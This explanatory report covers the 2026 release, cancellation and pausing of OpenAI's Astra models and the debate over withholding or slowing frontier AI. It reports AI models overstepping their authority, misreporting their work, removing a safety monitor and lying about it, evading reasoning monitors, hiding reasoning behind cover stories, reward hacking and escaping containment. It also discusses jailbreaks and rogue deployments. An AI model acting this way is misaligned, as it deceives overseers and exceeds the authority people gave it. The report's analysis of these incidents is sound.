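On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the planned delay, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A week later Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had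 usually been the more cautious company in public.

Altman presented the delay as an exception. According to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026), he wrote on X that day that reserving powerful models for "a chosen few" was a poor strategy. He said OpenAI needed a little longer to safely make the model generally available, "but hopefully not too long!"

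On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

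Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected it had seen some of the material in training. Its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. While working on these, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective environment and ran commands on the computer underneath.

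OpenAI argued that its safeguards were strong enough to release Astra, and did not rely on the clause about careless rivals in its framework. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once about six times in ten. OpenAI therefore also ran filters outside the model and watched for suspicious accounts.

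OpenAI also worried that the model might attack something nobody had asked it to attack, as the company's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. It gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of failures in its tests did not prove that the model was reliable in other settings. AISI then found that Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks much more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, according to an AFP story in ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results may be right, but AISI's result makes OpenAI's much less reassuring.

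Limiting access by identity reduces the danger from malicious users but does little about a model exceeding its instructions, which can happen with honest customers too. OpenAI relied on automatic monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious work. But it reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

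OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. A spokesperson had told reporters that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", but did not give the original date. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get Astra first so that they could deal with flaws in their systems. OpenAI planned to give paying ChatGPT subscribers access over the following days.

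The public version of Astra could review code and repair flaws but refused to write even a demonstration exploit. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full hacking functions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". This condition is even vaguer than Anthropic's, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell when it has been met.

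OpenAI also offered $1 billion in credits to water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. Recipients had six months to use the credits, and American organisations had priority. The offer was ten times the size of Anthropic's and went to organisations that can rarely afford large security teams. It may also win OpenAI customers, since Forlini reports that the company regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

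The safeguards could disrupt the public's use of the model. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, told reporters that the extra checks might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI warned that this could happen even in work with no obvious connection to security. Hugging Face had already had a similar problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it fight off OpenAI's agents and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead, Forlini reported.

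### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

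Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. An agent that meets an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open, can stop and ask or look for a way round it. Training that rewards finishing the task may teach the agent to look for a way round even when it should stop. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but overstepped its authority more.

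Sharing GPT-6.1 Astra only with trusted partners would not have solved this problem, because those partners would have been the first affected. OpenAI cancelled the release altogether and kept selling the earlier Astra.

KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed the decision but said regulators should check such judgments independently. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thought it "kind of crazy" that companies were still developing these abilities after months of incidents.

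### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, this time without a phased launch. Subscribers to several paid plans and developers using the API got both models on the first day, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reported that the company added filters for some security requests and said it was working to give more verified specialists access to less restricted tools.

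Since September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a widely used index of model ability at a lower launch price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises cost, with prices per token 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and a claimed 5.2-point gain on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. At launch, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

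The safety results were mixed. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they follow people's intentions. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI made them refuse a different range of high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

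OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its authority and reported its work badly. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that the company had brought overstepping back to about the level it accepted in September. OpenAI released the new model even though it was worse at reporting obstacles than the one already on sale. The summary doesn't give the size of the difference, which may have been small. thezvi thought that even similar scores were a bad sign, because models are getting better at recognising tests while people are giving them more demanding tasks.

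A day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI acknowledged that these "slow the pace of model releases". Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the post gives outsiders no vote.

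### The argument over "a chosen few"

Although their public statements differed, both companies ended up offering a general model with restrictions to the public and a less restricted one to organisations they had vetted.

| Model | What the company said | What it did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No plan for general access | Kept it limited, but released the safer Fable 5 to the public | Nine weeks |
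| GPT-5.6 | Broad access within weeks | Opened it to the public by September | Under ten weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Powerful models should not go only to "a chosen few" | Released the model, but reserved advanced hacking functions for selected testers | Just under four weeks after announcing the slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Below its standard for release | Cancelled it and released GPT-6.2 Astra | Seven weeks after the cancellation |

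The public's waiting times do not measure how much money the companies lost. Neither company has published figures for lost sales, and both were selling other strong models in the meantime.

OpenAI released Astra to the public with some functions restricted, so Altman could fairly say that he had kept his word. But those functions were what made Astra new, and for a security firm outside the programme, restricting them is little different from restricting the whole model. His argument is better supported for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered more useful for defence than attack.

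People who fear concentrated power object to developers choosing who gets access. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that scored 93.9 per cent on a standard programming test, compared with 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's best public model. Its first users included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which already dominate much of the software industry, though Anthropic allowed them to use it only for defence. Repairs to shared software such as Linux also protect people who never had access to the model, but a small company with its own software had nobody to look for flaws in it.

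Limited release gives governments power too. Officials who approve customers one at a time can favour some companies over others without having to explain why. The government that approved GPT-5.6's customers also controlled whether Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, and in September the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos, Semafor reported.

Other critics suspect that warnings about dangerous models serve as publicity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* called the timing of OpenAI's warnings "a little suspect", because cheaper models were putting pressure on its prices. Scarcity can support a high price, and Anthropic charged two and a half times as much per token for Mythos Preview as OpenAI later did for GPT-6 Astra, though a larger model may also cost more to run. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling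 risks*, citing The Information, noted that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about catastrophe. Publicity is also a poor explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model misled users and ignored limits.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, considers all of these arrangements too weak. He told Axios that keeping people in charge of their civilisation would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", and that governments should stop the creation of such systems. A limited release cannot meet his objection, because the company has already built the model and is using it by the time it chooses its partners.

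## Models that never leave the company

A company that cancels a release usually keeps the model. The company's researchers can still use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor, while customers, academics and governments see little or nothing of it. By November 2026 some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could ever safely release their strongest models, and some wanted the companies to stop building new ones.

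### What withholding leaves in place

Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but protects much less against a model that acts against its instructions, because the company's own staff still use it.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. Skilled AI researchers are those companies' scarcest resource, so a model that can do their work is very valuable. Using it privately also keeps it hidden from competitors and regulators. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company either to release its best model or to withhold it.

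Apollo's main fear was that a company would use a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, for AI research. If a model that has learned in training to get good scores by any means then writes training code and safety tests for the next model, it may pass on its faults or leave gaps in the tests. Staff might not notice, because they increasingly rely on the model's own account of its work. Apollo also warned that a few people could gain great power from systems the public did not know about.

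In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. He attributed most of that year's acceleration to earlier investments in research and computers, so people were still responsible for most of the progress. But he thought that as early as 2027 AI might produce many advances in training methods, too quickly for work on monitoring to keep up.

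A model also has more access inside the company than a customer would give it. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, however, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. An agent working on the company's code may have a chance to tamper with the company's safeguards, which a customer's chatbot does not. In October, OpenAI said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

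OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described the system responsible as an internal research prototype that it had deactivated. Withholding the model from the public did not prevent the attack.

### Who can look inside

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how the company monitored its agents.

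METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, inclination and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR described weaknesses in its agreements with the companies. A company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also remove private details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The exercise still shows that outsiders can examine a model the public never sees if the company agrees.

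*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules require companies to disclose little about how they develop AI systems and use them internally, and that most duties begin when a company releases a system. A company that never releases its best model may therefore never be subject to those duties. President Biden's executive order on AI was an exception because it required reports during training, but Trump revoked it.

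The public also presses companies to correct faults it can see. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it to everyone. When an internal model has a fault, only employees can complain, and their employer decides what to do about it.

### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some unreleased models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

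The sources blamed the way companies train and monitor models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. If it passes by cheating, the reward reinforces the cheating. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, including ways around its safeguards.

Staff have tried to catch this by monitoring models' written reasoning. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company can accidentally teach a model to do this. If the program that grades a model penalizes suspicious passages in its reasoning, the model can raise its score by leaving those passages out while still cheating. OpenAI's September training guidelines therefore recommended hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express'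 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

One of three options staff were debating was to offer narrow products, which would let a customer use a strong model for a field such as science or mathematics without access to everything it can do.

| Option | Misuse by customers | Misbehaviour inside the company | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Prevented unless someone steals the model | Remains | Only what the company discloses |
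| Narrow products | Reduced | Remains | How the model behaves in a few fields |
| No further training | Limited to models that already exist | Limited to models that already exist | No change |

Some insiders thought the control problem could be solved, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. One researcher argued that models smarter than their makers could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Someone who accepts this has little reason to prefer internal use, since the models would be deceiving the company's own employees. For someone who expects a solution, internal use with careful monitoring could provide the time and evidence to find one.

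An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded more directly to the proposal to withhold models, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Faisal noted that neither company has announced a plan to end public releases permanently.

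Outsiders cannot check the most important claims. Axios did not name its sources or say how many worked at each company, and some of the people who described the debate over further training worked at neither. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Nobody has published the tests in which the models were supposedly impossible to control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* pointed out that Axios included no executive's response to employees' charge that executives had lost touch with the risks and might put profits first.

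The general complaint about monitoring has better support. Pachocki wrote under his own name that he expected the main methods of checking models' intentions to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had made a similar point in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Anthropic's employees also had little to gain financially from alarming the public days after the company's shares began trading. But none of this confirms that a particular model was beyond control.

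### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

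The New York Times had seen messages from the exchange, so this is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the fears staff described to Axios. Two employees also said workers had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly each time.

Outside researchers described a similar reception. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems using one of Anthropic's models. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

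Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but thought its competitors were not much better.

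Nobody can say whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have stopped the attack. But they seem to have identified a real gap, because OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring afterwards and wrote that the incident had shown it should not rely on closed test environments alone.

In this case the launch date put pressure on tests inside the company, before the public had access. An internal-only model would have no launch date, which might relieve that pressure. But managers would still want to use it to develop the next model, and safety staff would lose one of the fixed points at which they could object.

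### The pauses of 2026

Both companies interrupted or delayed training in 2026, which limited what their own staff could do as well as what the public could use.

| Company | What it held up | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research systems after the Hugging Face attack, and because Astra might be dangerous |
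| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, by November | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | To strengthen security |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the August measures required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its models' behaviour and its safeguards in smaller runs. Its expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

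OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish whether a likely serious violation was a false alarm. If they could not show that it was, they were expected to pause the work. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. IT Home reported that OpenAI has since built a control that stops research models within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the remaining delay is therefore the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

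The August measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused again and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The next week it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model.

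Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incident, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom. After an October report on models that exploit loopholes in their training, the company also removed live internet access from all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Faisal.

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to the pause, so OpenAI had a concrete reason to want rules that applied to everyone.

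### Slowing training instead of release

Three proposals in 2026 were meant to supply such rules. The first, *Pacing the Frontier*, was a July appeal by staff of leading AI companies. Its signatories wanted governments to have a workable way to slow development ready before they needed it. People could support this without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic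 committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Altman promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see models that the public never would, which addresses Apollo's complaint more directly than a delayed launch does.

The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He and Amodei agreed in public, so the dispute is not simply between worried researchers and their bosses.

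Pachocki made the most specific proposal, on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not pass until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. If p is that probability, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to two correct tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.15 and a perplexity of 3.16, so it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perfect score is 1.

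OpenAI tested its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. The perplexity column is correct only if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associated with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
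| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that he could not predict |

Pachocki argued that ordinary tests become outdated because models soon get almost everything right, while perplexity has remained useful since GPT-2. Perplexity can also show progress before anyone knows which dangerous ability to test for. But he admitted that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins.

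### Objections to the perplexity limit

Companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p summed over the passage is 100 for both. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.00 per token, while one that splits it into 125 scores 0.80 and looks much more advanced. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy.

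Companies would also need to use the same test text. Microsoft scored its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, and outsiders can't verify scores on private code.

The limit would also miss much of what makes models more capable. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning and other training that can greatly improve its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki listed this weakness himself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed o1 and the reasoning models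 that followed it, up to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz still thought the measure useful and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

A company could also manipulate the score, since a limit would give it a reason to make its models look less capable. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

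Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that companies obeying the limit would keep discovering better training methods, and a rival could steal the accumulated discoveries and use them all at once. He preferred to cap computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus took the opposite view, because much of the recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on the total would not restrict.

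Even a perfect measure would need a rule for applying it. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters noted that he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. That body could eventually fill in the details.

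### The case against slowing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem, without its rivals' permission. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company can do so. But they came after its models had escaped, and pausing put it at a disadvantage while a competitor released a new model.

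The New Voice of Ukraine reported that Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. This objection gets stronger the longer the slowdown lasts. If American companies lead by four months, an 11-day pause uses up about 9 per cent of the lead and a six-week delay about a third. A limit that lasted until researchers found a better way to monitor models could use up all of it, unless Chinese companies accepted the same limit. Developers of open-weight models would have to accept it too, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether they would.

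Executives on both sides also say that delay leads to more deaths and slower growth, because better models could speed up medicine and science. This is a stronger objection to ending training than to Amodei's proposal, which would only slow progress. Both the benefits and the worst of the harms are forecasts.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the fears a distraction that did not justify regulation. He argued that companies would face enormous civil and criminal liability if their models did damage, and said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models proved unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that victims can trace to it, but that incentive is weaker when nobody outside the company knows the model exists. Liability also comes too late for a disaster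 whose damages exceed what the company can pay. Nvidia has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would reduce demand for its chips.

Critics have also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of slowing progress to control the market, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Leading companies that agreed to limit their own training could protect their position, particularly if the same limits stopped smaller rivals from catching up. Outside evaluators could check whether a limit was technically justified, but only if the companies that benefited from it did not choose the evaluators.
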